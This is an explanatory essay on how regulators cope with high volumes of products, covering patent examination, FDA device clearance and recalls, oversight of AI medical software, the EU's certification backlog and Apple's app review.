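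Lack of time is the most likely reason examiners become more lenient. Frakes and Wasserman found that grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually drifted down while an examiner stayed in the same grade, which suggests that age is not the cause. The jumps also occurred at lower promotions that left supervision unchanged, so reduced supervision can't explain those jumps.

Whether hurried AI reviewers would make the same mistake depends on who has the burden of proof. A patent examiner must give reasons for a rejection but not for a grant, so an examiner who runs out of time grants the patent. If an AI developer had to prove that a product was safe, a reviewer short of time could refuse it or ask for more evidence. Hurried reviewers might then keep more good products off the market instead of letting more bad ones through. The drug studies can't show whether this would happen, since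 they cover only drugs that the FDA approved.

### The case for light review

Lemley accepts that patent examiners are rushed and let bad patents through, but argues that the patent office is right not to examine them more closely. Most patents are worthless. At most 2% lead to a lawsuit and under 0.2% reach trial, and he guesses that only about 5% are either litigated or licensed for money. Examining those few thoroughly in court costs less than examining every patent thoroughly at the start. He calls this rational ignorance, an economist's term for not seeking information that costs more than it is worth.

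When Lemley wrote, patent examiners spent about 18 hours on an application. He estimated that doubling that time would cost $1.52 billion a year, mostly in higher fees and legal bills for applicants. If the extra time prevented a tenth of patents from being issued, it would save a tenth of the $2.62 billion that companies spent on patent lawsuits and licensing, or $262 million. Even if it prevented every patent that courts would later strike down, it would cost more than it saved, by his figures.

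Wasserman and Frakes (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, used their data to reach the opposite conclusion. According to Jotwell's summary, doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million. Fewer lawsuits would save about $490 million, and fewer challenges before the patent office's own tribunal about $110 million. Those two savings total less than the cost, so the conclusion depends on the other $300 million, which comes from applicants. Lemley assumed that applicants would spend more, because careful examiners would raise more objections, which lawyers would charge to answer. Wasserman and Frakes expect fewer rounds of argument, because hurried examiners write poor objections that take longer to resolve. These savings exclude the higher prices that customers pay because of invalid patents, which would strengthen the case for more time.

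Many AI models resemble Lemley's worthless patents in that hardly anyone downloads them, and a 40-hour review of a model nobody uses is a waste. But his argument relies on a second, more careful review before much harm occurs. A bad patent does little damage until its owner demands money from someone, who can then hire lawyers to spend hundreds of hours attacking it. Light review or none is also reasonable for a furniture shop's assistant, because if it pays out too many refunds, the shop will probably notice and change the limit. A criminal who uses a model to write malicious software, however, can do serious harm the first time, and no court or regulator can then recall every copy of the model.

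## What happened to medical device clearance as devices multiplied?

The United States has relied on light review for most medical devices for fifty years. Before 1976, a company could generally sell a new device without the FDA's permission. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, gave thousands of women serious infections, and Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which sort devices into three classes by risk.

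Makers of class I devices, such as bandages, must follow general rules, such as those on manufacturing quality. Class II devices, such as infusion pumps and MRI scanners, must also meet requirements written for their type. Class III devices, the riskiest, normally need PMA. To get it, the maker has to show that the device is reasonably safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

### How comparison replaced testing

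A new device falls into class III by default, so without an exception the maker of a slightly better thermometer would have to run a trial. Section 510(k) of the amended law provides one. The maker notifies the FDA 90 days before it plans to start selling the device and names a predicate. FDA reviewers first check that the two devices have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and that the new device performs as well as the old one. Most submissions contain laboratory tests but no clinical trial.

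A new device's predicate, the earlier device it is compared to, may never have been tested for safety. Devices already on sale in 1976 could stay on the market and serve as predicates, so a device cleared this year may trace back, through a chain of predicates, to one that no regulator examined. A maker can also combine predicates, citing, for example, one for an implant's shape and another for its material. If there is no suitable predicate, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to assess the device on its own merits. These requests take far more work, and the FDA receives only about 70 or 80 a year.

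### From hernia mesh to prolapse mesh

A series of comparisons with earlier devices can lead to clearance for a very different use, as happened with surgical mesh. Surgeons had repaired hernias with synthetic mesh since the 1950s, so new versions needed only clearance. In 1996 the FDA cleared ProteGen, a polyester sling from Boston Scientific that supported the urethra in women with incontinence. The material was familiar, but surgeons now placed it against the vaginal wall instead of inside the abdomen.

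Two years later the FDA cleared TVT, a Johnson & Johnson sling, with ProteGen as a predicate. TVT had the same purpose but used a different plastic, and surgeons inserted it differently. In 1999 Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen because it was wearing through patients' tissue. TVT's clearance stood, and later slings cited TVT as a predicate.

In 2002 the FDA cleared the first mesh specifically for pelvic organ prolapse, in which the bladder or womb sinks into the vagina. Kits with tools for inserting such mesh followed in 2004. Their mesh was larger than the meshes already on sale and treated a different condition, but the FDA accepted the kits as equivalent. Thousands of injury reports followed. In 2016 the agency moved mesh for repairing prolapse through the vagina into class III, so makers had to prove it was safe and effective. In 2019 the FDA concluded that the remaining makers had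 not done so and ordered them to stop selling it.

TVT did well in later trials, so a device with a recalled predicate isn't necessarily bad. But reviewers had no good way to tell from clearance which devices descended from the early meshes would turn out like TVT and which would turn out like the prolapse kits.

Small differences between devices and their predicates can add up to a large increase in risk. *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) found that the newest predicate in a submission was on average 3.6 years old and the oldest 7.4. At those intervals, a chain from 1976 to 2018 would have between six and twelve links. Suppose each device is 10% riskier than its predicate, a difference that laboratory tests could easily miss. After six links the risk is 1.1⁶ ≈ 1.8 times the original, and after twelve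 it is 1.1¹² ≈ 3.1 times. Differences can also make devices safer, and makers usually intend them to, but clearance is weak because nobody compares the latest device with the first.

### What the two routes cost

The table draws on the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in September 2025, and on its *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026). The PMA column includes major changes to approved devices if the changes need substantial new clinical data. The last three rows of that column leave out the few applications that went to an outside advisory panel.

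| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions received, 2025 | 4,151 | 90 |
| Average FDA staff hours per review, 2025 | 104 | 2,077 |
| Average days to decision, 2024 submissions | 144 | 320 |
| Days of that with the FDA | 75 | 171 |
| Decisions that went against the maker, 2024 submissions | 4.7% | 12.7% |

A PMA review takes twenty times as many staff hours as a 510(k) review but only a little over twice as many days. In both routes, much of the wait is for the maker to answer the FDA's questions. The 4.7% understates how many 510(k)s fail, because makers withdrew or abandoned about a tenth of the submissions accepted in 2025 before the FDA reached a decision.

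The fees differ by even more than the hours. By law, the fee for a 510(k) is 4.5% of the fee for a PMA application. In 2023 a 510(k) cost $19,870, or $4,967 for a small business, and a PMA application cost roughly $440,000. The clinical trials for a PMA usually cost far more than the fee.

PMA, the strictest device pathway, also has a quicker route for variants. To change an approved device, the maker files a supplement instead of starting again, and reviewers handle the simplest kind in 28 hours on average. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, counted 2,210 authorized supplements and 41 original PMAs in 2025. PMA therefore relies heavily on earlier decisions once the first version of a device has passed.

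### How the FDA kept the work manageable

The simplest remedy was to stop reviewing low-risk devices. In the early 1990s, makers sent the FDA roughly 6,000 510(k) submissions a year. A 1997 law exempted most class I device types from this review, and in 2017 the agency exempted over 1,000 class II types. Makers of exempt devices still have to register and follow manufacturing rules. Lighter review need not lead to more injuries. The economist Parker Rogers found no measurable increase after the FDA moved certain device types to a lower class.

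Under the second remedy, also used for drugs, device makers have paid user fees since 2002, and the FDA has promised in return to meet targets for review speed. Fees brought in $420 million in 2025, while the review program cost $683 million, according to the FDA. The current target is to decide 95% of 510(k)s within 90 days, not counting days spent waiting for the maker. The agency decided about 99% of 2024 submissions on time.

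That figure is a poor measure of how long makers wait. The FDA and the industry also share a target for total time, which includes the maker's days. They missed it for 2024 submissions, which averaged 139 days against a goal of 124. (This average excludes the fastest and slowest 2%, which is why it is lower than the one in the table.) Waits may be getting longer. In the first half of 2026, clearance took about 156 days on average, about a week longer than the year before, according to analysts quoted by MedTech Dive (2026). The average for PMA rose from about 402 days to 599, but there were only 23 approvals, and a few slow cases account for much of the rise.

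Decisions also cluster just before the deadline. About 40% of decisions on 2025 510(k) submissions came between day 85 and day 90, based on percentiles in the FDA's quarterly figures. This resembles the rush that Carpenter and colleagues found in drug approvals. Clustering alone doesn't prove that device reviewers are careless, since people often use all the time they have. Diana Zuckerman, a longstanding critic of device regulation, argued in *FDA Public Meeting on MDUFA VI* that 510(k) fees are too small to pay for reviews that are both thorough and fast. She wants higher fees or longer deadlines.

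The third remedy, outside reviewers, has mostly failed. Since 1997 the maker of an eligible device has been able to hire an FDA-accredited organization to review its submission, which was meant to free FDA staff for harder cases. The organization sends a recommendation to the FDA, which still makes the decision. The law excludes class III devices, permanent implants and life-supporting devices.

Outside reviewers handled 9.3% of submissions at the peak in 2008 and 2.4% in 2020. According to the FDA, they had 67 submissions in 2025, down from 77 in 2023. The 2025 figure is under 2% of the total. BioWorld, a trade publication, concluded that the program had only a modest effect on the agency's workload.

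Poor review quality is one reason for the decline. FDA staff often found the outside reviews inadequate and repeated part of the work, so makers paid for a private review and then waited for a government one. In 2021 the agency also withdrew one organization's accreditation for misrepresenting the identity, qualifications and signature of its final reviewer. From the start, makers have chosen and paid their reviewers, so a reviewer who raises many objections may lose customers, and the FDA has little reason to trust a review that raises few.

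### Recalls among devices and their predicates

Recalls offer a way to check whether comparison lets hazards through. The FDA puts a recall in class I, its most serious category, when a device is reasonably likely to cause serious injury or death. (These classes are separate from the three risk classes, and confusingly run the other way.)

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, examined all 156 cleared devices that had class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates they could identify, 56 (44.1%) relied on a predicate that had also had a class I recall. American rules allow this. Many of the 156 also served as predicates in the clearance of 265 later devices.

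The 44.1% figure is not very informative on its own, because the sample contains only devices that went wrong. For a more useful comparison, Kadakia and colleagues matched recalled predicates with similar ones that had no class I recall and followed the devices cleared on the basis of each. The risk of a class I recall was 6.4 times as high for devices cleared on the basis of recalled predicates as for the others (95% confidence interval, 3.59 to 11.40).

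Devices based on recalled predicates may be recalled more often because they inherit the predicates' flaws. But a maker with poor quality control may use its own earlier device as a predicate, so both recalls could come from the same factory problem. Some kinds of device are also more dangerous than others, and matching may not remove that difference entirely. The study shows that a recalled predicate is a useful enough warning sign to justify a closer look at the new device, but not that banning such predicates would cut recalls to a sixth.

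Everhart and colleagues studied far more devices and found a smaller effect. They used software to extract predicates from the documents of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. Of these devices, 4,007 (11.4%) later had a class I or class II recall. Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 9.31 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none. Devices that cited more predicates also had more recalls. Devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls, perhaps because problems with an older device have had time to emerge.

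Only 0.8% of the devices, about 280, cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. If those predicates caused the whole difference, they would account for about 280 × 0.0931 ≈ 26 of the 4,007 recalled devices. Banning them would impose little burden but would prevent very few recalls. MedTech Dive noted that the two teams drew different conclusions. Kadakia and colleagues called for safeguards, while Everhart and colleagues said regulators would have to weigh several factors before changing the rules. In September 2023 the FDA published draft guidance on choosing predicates, which encourages manufacturers to avoid predicates with design-related recalls.

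Devices approved through PMA, the stricter review, also have many recalls. Maryam Mooghali and colleagues examined 193 high-risk devices for treating patients that the FDA approved through PMA between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35.2% had had a serious recall and 10.4% a class I recall, as Craven (2026) reported in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. The median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years, whereas the main trials had typically followed patients for six to nine months.

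Most features of the devices, their trials and their reviews did not predict which devices would have a serious recall. But recalls were more likely for life-supporting devices and for devices whose approval came with an order for further studies, which suggests that FDA reviewers had some idea where the evidence was weak. Class I recalls affected 33.3% of devices whose main trial had no comparison group, but 6.3% of those whose main trial included a comparison group treated at the same time. These percentages are uncertain because the class I group had only 20 devices, and makers may choose weaker trials for devices that are hard to test. The difference is still a hint that better evidence before approval helps.

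A faulty pacemaker is more likely to prompt a recall than a faulty thermometer, however well each was reviewed, so the gap between the 35.2% and Everhart's 11.4% doesn't show that clearance works better than PMA. But Craven attributes 71.7% of the recalls in Mooghali's study to pre-market causes, most often design flaws. Those flaws already existed when the FDA approved the devices, and reviews averaging about 2,000 hours didn't catch them.

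Recalls are a poor measure of harm. Many involve a repair, a software update or a new label, and the device stays in use. A recall of ten units counts the same as a recall of 100,000, and a careful maker may recall a product over a fault that others would ignore. Older devices have also had longer to be recalled. In Everhart's data, a device cleared in 2003 had 17 years, while one cleared in 2018 had about two. Some harmful products stay on sale for years, as prolapse mesh did. Injuries per patient would be a better measure, but hospitals and makers report injuries unevenly, and often nobody knows how many patients have a given device.

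### Did the number of devices cause the weakness?

In recent years, submissions have risen little and reviewers have not spent less time on each, which suggests that the number of products has not overwhelmed clearance. The FDA received 3,830 510(k)s in 2020 and 4,151 in 2025, with ups and downs in between. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, counted about 750 clearances a quarter from 2016 to 2025, rising by only 1.9 a quarter, or roughly 10% over the decade. Clearances of AI-enabled devices grew much faster, but from a very small base. According to the FDA, the number of 510(k)s waiting for a decision has stayed below 2,000 since 2004.

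Reviewers also seem to spend more time on each submission than they used to. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court cited averages of 20 hours for a 510(k) and 1,200 for a PMA. The 510(k) average is now 104 hours. The agency may have counted hours differently then, but a fivefold increase suggests that reviewers have not become increasingly overwhelmed.

The flat totals don't reflect all the pressure on the FDA. They are flat partly because the FDA exempted so many devices. Makers' requests for advice before applying, which take staff time to answer, rose from 3,383 in 2020 to 4,502 in 2025. Submissions of all kinds reached 21,780 in 2025, about 5% more than the year before, according to MedTech Dive.

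A better explanation is that the standard was weak from the start. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, concluded this in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a report the FDA had requested. Its committee found that clearance mostly establishes that a new device resembles an old one, which is no evidence of safety or effectiveness because nobody systematically assessed the old devices. The committee thought adjustments could not fix this, and recommended replacing clearance for class II devices with a system that would combine review before sale with monitoring afterwards. It said it lacked the data to judge whether cleared devices were generally dangerous. Critics objected that the committee had no members from the device industry. The FDA kept the 510(k) clearance route.

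The number of devices helps explain why the weak standard has lasted. Congress expected the FDA to eventually require premarket approval (PMA) for the class III types that were on sale before 1976. That work took decades, and the Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the FDA had cleared 228 submissions for class III devices between 2003 and 2007 by comparing them with earlier devices.

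The FDA received 4,151 510(k)s in 2025. Giving each one the average PMA review of 2,077 staff hours would take about 8.6 million hours, or about 5,000 full-time reviewers. The FDA's main device review office had fewer than 1,200 full-time posts in the program that year. The country could afford 5,000 reviewers, but makers would also need thousands of clinical trials a year, many of them for devices that differ from an older one only in size or shape. Adding staff without changing the standard would achieve less. However long reviewers spent on prolapse mesh, the legal question was still whether it was equivalent to a mesh already on sale.

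## How has approval coped with medical software that keeps changing?

A hip implant stays the same after the FDA clears it, but a company can change its X-ray-reading program every month. Regulators call this kind of program "software as a medical device", meaning software that has its own medical purpose and isn't part of a physical device. One example is a program that looks for strokes in scans from any hospital's scanner. The term excludes the code inside an infusion pump, which FDA reviewers examine together with the pump.

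In principle, the maker of a cleared device needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model on new scans can be such a change, so one program can require many submissions.

### More AI devices in a flat total

The FDA's public list of authorized devices that use AI includes both software and machines with AI built in. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, counts 1,614 entries as of 4 September 2026, including 18 authorizations from 2016, 235 from 2024 and 335 from 2025. Lee and Youn (2026) used a slightly earlier version of the list in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, and found that 96.2% of the 1,430 authorizations up to the end of 2025 had come through 510(k).

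Each entry on the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices records an authorization decision, so a new version that needed its own authorization appears as a second entry. FDA staff find entries mainly by looking for AI terms in public summaries, and the agency warns in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive.

The FDA has kept up with this growth so far. In nine years, AI devices have gone from under 1% to about 11% of the devices it clears annually, while the total has stayed at roughly 3,000. AI devices also don't seem to wait longer than others. Their median time to clearance in 2025 was 142 days, according to IntuitionLabs, and the average for all 510(k)s submitted in 2024 was 144 days.

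Most of these devices do one narrow job. Lee and Youn found that radiology accounted for 77.5% of authorizations from 2023 to 2025. A program that looks for one disease in one kind of scan is fairly easy to test, because doctors can establish the right answer for each scan. A review of 1,016 authorizations up to December 2024, which IntuitionLabs cites, found no large language models among them. The FDA's record with imaging software is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle medical chatbots.

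### Software that never reaches the FDA

The workload has also stayed manageable because most health software needs no review. Nobody publishes a count of these unreviewed products, but the health-data company IQVIA estimated in 2021 that more than 350,000 health apps were available to consumers, over 90,000 of them released in 2020. At that pace, developers would release more apps in a week than there are products on the FDA's entire list. Reviewing 90,000 apps a year at the 510(k) average of 104 hours each would take about 5,500 full-time staff.

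Many of those apps count steps or remind people to drink water, and reviewing them would be a waste. General chatbots are a harder case. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health. The FDA has not authorized ChatGPT as a device, a status that depends largely on what a product's maker intends it for. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that AI is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and that the FDA generally doesn't count administrative tools and general wellness information as devices. A patient may use a general assistant for diagnosis even though its maker never offered it for that.

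The FDA and Congress drew these boundaries in several steps. In 2013 the agency announced that it would use enforcement discretion for many mobile apps. Such an app may legally be a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules because the risk is low. One of the agency's examples is an app that gives people with diagnosed anxiety a coping skill to practice each day. The FDA can easily reverse this policy because doing so doesn't require a new law.

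Congress went further in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which took several kinds of software out of the legal definition of a device, including software for hospital administration, healthy living and electronic patient records. The act also excludes some decision-support software, which advises health professionals about patients. This software qualifies only if it does not analyze medical images or signals and the professional can check the reasons for its advice. A program that suggests an antibiotic and shows the guideline behind the suggestion can qualify, but one that finds tumors in scans or advises patients directly cannot.

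In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the decision-support and wellness exclusions. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. It still considers whether the software supports or replaces a professional's judgment, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The new wellness guidance lets a wristband estimate blood pressure without clearance if the maker offers the estimate only for general wellness. Six months earlier, the FDA had sent a warning letter to Whoop, which sells such a band.

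These exclusions let reviewers concentrate on riskier software, but they make hazards harder to count. Makers of excluded software generally have no duty to report injuries to the FDA, so a low number of known injuries would be weak evidence that these products are safe.

### Approving changes in advance

For software that does need review, the FDA handles constant change mainly through the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the maker submits with the device. In the plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make, describes how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan exactly (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

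The first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorized them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). They suit software that changes in steps, but some models could keep learning from each new patient. As of November 2024, the FDA had not authorized any device that did so, according to Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate.

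Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how a plan works in practice. The FDA authorized version 1, which used only CT scans, along with a PCCP. The maker then built version 2 by adding a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the maker, describe in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* how they tested version 2.

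They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Neither version had trained on these patients. Version 2 had to pass two kinds of test:

- Its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, had to be above 30%, and its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly rules out, above 80%.
- Neither figure could be more than 10 percentage points below version 1's, even after allowing for chance.

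Version 2 found 37 of the 83 sick patients and version 1 found 34, so sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Version 2 also raised 26 false alarms among the other 217 patients, compared with 29 for version 1. The two versions gave the same answer for 290 of the 300 patients. Allowing for chance, the true change in sensitivity could be between a loss of 1.2 points and a gain of 9.1. Version 2 therefore passed, although the test didn't show that it was better.

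The choice of comparison matters more than this small gain. If a maker compared each version only with the one before it, sensitivity could fall a few points with every update, much as small differences can add up along a chain of predicates. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues compared version 2 with the version the FDA had authorized, and the fixed minimums applied whichever version was used for comparison.

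Reusing the same test patients is a weakness if the updates continue. A maker that tries 20 new versions on the same 300 people and releases the best will sometimes pick one that scored well by chance. Testing on new patients would prevent this but is expensive. In this case, surgeons had taken lung tissue from 94.7% of the patients, which helped establish the right diagnosis. Another weakness is that under a PCCP the maker, not an FDA reviewer, judges whether each new version has passed.

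With a PCCP, a regulator approves a range of versions instead of a single one, which should help when updates are frequent. But few AI devices have one. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%), as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 (16.7%), and IntuitionLabs cites 30 of 295 in 2025 (10.2%). These counts cannot all be right, since the last two add up to 58, more than Dabek's total for all three years, but even the highest rate would mean that five in six devices had no plan.

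Dabek and colleagues could not identify the barriers. One may be that a maker has to know today what it will want to change in two years and design the test for that change. The FDA's savings are small so far. If each of the 43 plans replaces one average 510(k) a year, reviewers save about 4,500 hours a year, the work of two or three people.

The FDA has also considered reviewing software makers instead of each version of their software. It tried this in its Pre-Cert pilot, and the imaging company Harrison.ai has petitioned it to do so for some radiology software.

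### Recalls of AI devices

Two studies have checked how often authorized AI devices go wrong. One of them, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall records up to November 2024. It found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Of those recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for all 510(k) devices.

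This overstates the problem, because some devices were recalled many times. Only 3.4% of devices had their first recall within a year, and about 8% within five years. The early share is also high partly because many AI devices are too new to have had later recalls. A device cleared in early 2024, for example, could not yet have had a recall in its third year. Everhart and colleagues found that 11.4% of cleared devices in general had been recalled, though they followed most of them for longer. These figures don't suggest that AI devices are recalled unusually often.

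Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose public FDA summary reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or their data (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. They suggest that investors may press these companies to launch early. Another possibility is that publicly traded companies sell more of the large scanners and other machines, which can be recalled for faults unrelated to AI. At least 27 of the 182 recalls involved physical or biochemical hazards.

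The link between recalls and missing clinical evidence looks weaker in the second study. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 (4.8%) were recalled, after a median of 458 days. Devices with no information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the plausible range is 0.84 to 3.52, so the effect could be large or there could be none. They still conclude that missing evidence and recalls are associated, but the range is too wide to support that.

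Clearance by comparison may also suit AI badly because the earlier device can do a different job or contain no AI. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third descended from devices without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next, so a program that does one job could help clear a program that does another. Hernia mesh led to prolapse mesh in a similar way, but the AI devices don't have the same record of injuries. Muehlematter and colleagues found that only a few recalls might have involved the AI itself.

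Recall counts probably leave out many software faults. A maker can fix a program with an ordinary update, and Lee and colleagues could not count updates not labeled as recalls. A broken pump is also easier to notice than a missed tumor, which a doctor may never connect with the software.

### Generative AI and the trade for monitoring

Chatbots and other generative AI are much harder to test than a program that reads one kind of scan. Suppose a chatbot asks patients about their chest pain and tells them whether to go to hospital. Patients can describe the same pain in many ways, and the chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days. It may also start with general information and give more direct instructions as the conversation goes on.

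In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on such products, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is not policy or even draft guidance, and the agency left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The chest-pain chatbot would rank high on both, since it tells patients what to do and a wrong answer could kill someone.

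Testing before sale would have two parts, loosely modeled on how doctors qualify. For benchmarking, the maker would run the device through standard tests of medical knowledge, safety and communication. Clinical confirmation would then check the device against real patients or their records. Arnold & Porter describe several forms of clinical confirmation, including "shadow deployment", in which the chatbot would answer real patients' questions in a working clinic, but nobody would see or act on the answers until doctors had compared them with their own. Riskier devices might need a full clinical study. Outside organizations might run some of the tests.

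The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring can catch faults that a small test misses. Suppose the maker tests 1,000 conversations and finds no dangerous answers. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. If patients hold 100,000 conversations a month, up to 300 could be dangerous. At that rate, doctors who read a random 1,000 each month would expect to find about three, and the maker could correct the fault. Testing 100,000 conversations before launch would also find the fault, but it would cost much more and use invented patients.

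The trade only works if the monitoring happens and the harm in the meantime is tolerable. Three hundred dangerous answers about chest pain may not be tolerable. Experience with drugs is also discouraging, since makers of the drugs approved in 2008 were slow to finish the follow-up studies they had promised. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) points out that the post-market ideas may need new legal powers. She adds that the FDA has offered device makers a similar trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

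Many of these devices would also run on another company's base model. If that company updates the model, the chatbot's answers may change even if the chatbot's maker has done nothing. A PCCP is of limited help because the maker cannot list changes it doesn't know about. The FDA is considering responses ranging from having makers record such changes internally to requiring its permission first, and has asked how makers could detect the changes.

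It also proposed voluntary master files on base models. A master file is a confidential document that a supplier gives the FDA and that device makers can cite with the supplier's permission. Suppliers of materials and components already use them. The developer of a base model could file one describing how it built and tested the model, and reviewers could use it for every device that runs on that model.

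A master file would cut repetition, but reviewers would still have to decide on every device. Suppose 50 devices use the same base model, and reviewers spend 20 of the 104 hours in an average review understanding it. Doing that work only once would save 980 of the 5,200 total hours, or 19%. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a master file would not authorize the base model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

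RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), objects to testing for general "competency" and prefers tests of the specific tasks a device performs. It also wants the FDA to decide first whether a product is a device at all, using the Cures Act exclusions. It warns that sharp lines between risk categories would lead makers to design products around those lines. The worry is reasonable, though any exemption creates the same incentive.

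AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, opposes new monitoring duties for every AI device, according to MedTech Dive. It argues that existing quality rules already cover monitoring and that requirements should depend on risk. The FDA could accept that argument for low-risk devices. But if makers got the lighter review without the extra monitoring, patients would face uncertainty that nobody was measuring.

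Formal rules may take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices that change in 2019 and finished its guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in 2024. Covington expects that policy may meanwhile emerge from decisions on individual devices, as it did with the first PCCPs.

### Europe's shortage of certifiers

The European Union sent more software to review while the United States was sending less. Under the old EU rules, most medical software was in class I, the lowest, and makers certified it themselves. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. Its makers need a certificate from a notified body, a private organization that a government has authorized to assess devices.

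The notified bodies could not keep up with applications. They had to meet stricter standards before they could issue certificates under the new law, and devices already on sale needed new certificates too. By October 2022, makers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. About 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. At the rate they were then working, the notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by that time.

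In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others, including most of the software that had moved up from class I. This kept products on the market, but a device loses the extra time if its maker significantly changes its design or purpose. Software makers may therefore put off significant improvements until they can get a certificate.

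Europe's backlog is good evidence that review can break down when there are too few reviewers for the work. It is weaker evidence about cheap new products, because much of the backlog consisted of old devices that the law required to be reviewed again all at once. A slower schedule, or more notified bodies at the start, would have prevented part of it.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform that would move some software back into lower classes and end the five-year limit on certificates. Makers and notified bodies could also agree on planned changes in advance, much as a PCCP allows. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. The AI Act already has a similar exception for high-risk systems, which need no new assessment for changes the provider specified in the first one. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the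 act doesn't define how detailed that specification must be. A maker therefore cannot be sure in advance which updates the specification covers.

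## What does app store review show about screening at high volume?

Apple reviews every app and every update before iPhone owners can download it. In autumn 2026, its App Store received about as many submissions every four hours as the 8,120 applications that Europe's notified bodies struggled to handle. Each approval covers one version of a product that may have taken a week to make, much as it would if a gatekeeper had to approve every agent configuration.

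### How Apple and Google review apps

Much of what outsiders know about how Apple reviews apps comes from a 2021 trial in which Apple's managers had to explain the process. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, had sued Apple in 2020 over its control of iPhone apps and payments.

Software first checks each submission for malware and violations of Apple's rules, according to MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021). A person then checks that the app works as described and requests only the access it needs. For example, a tic-tac-toe game that requests a user's health data should fail. This check matters because many malicious apps pose as useful ones and trick users into granting permission, which the phone's own defenses can't easily prevent.

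A developer whose app is rejected can fix it and resubmit, argue with the reviewer, or appeal. PC Gamer's *Apple employs 500 people to check every single App Store submission manually* explains that a committee of Apple managers, the Executive Review Board, has the final say. iMore's *Apple says less than 1% of app rejections appealed by developers* reports that developers appeal fewer than 1% of rejections and that Apple usually upholds its decision. This doesn't show the rejections are right, since a developer in a hurry may find it quicker to change the app than to argue.

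Updates go through the same process. They made up 60% of reviews, according to trial documents quoted in AppleInsider's *First look at App Store human review station*. Apple can also remove an app after approving it. The company's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 166,899 removals that year and 26,305 appeals against removal, of which 423 (1.6%) succeeded. Apple says most of the appeals concerned illegal or fraudulent apps.

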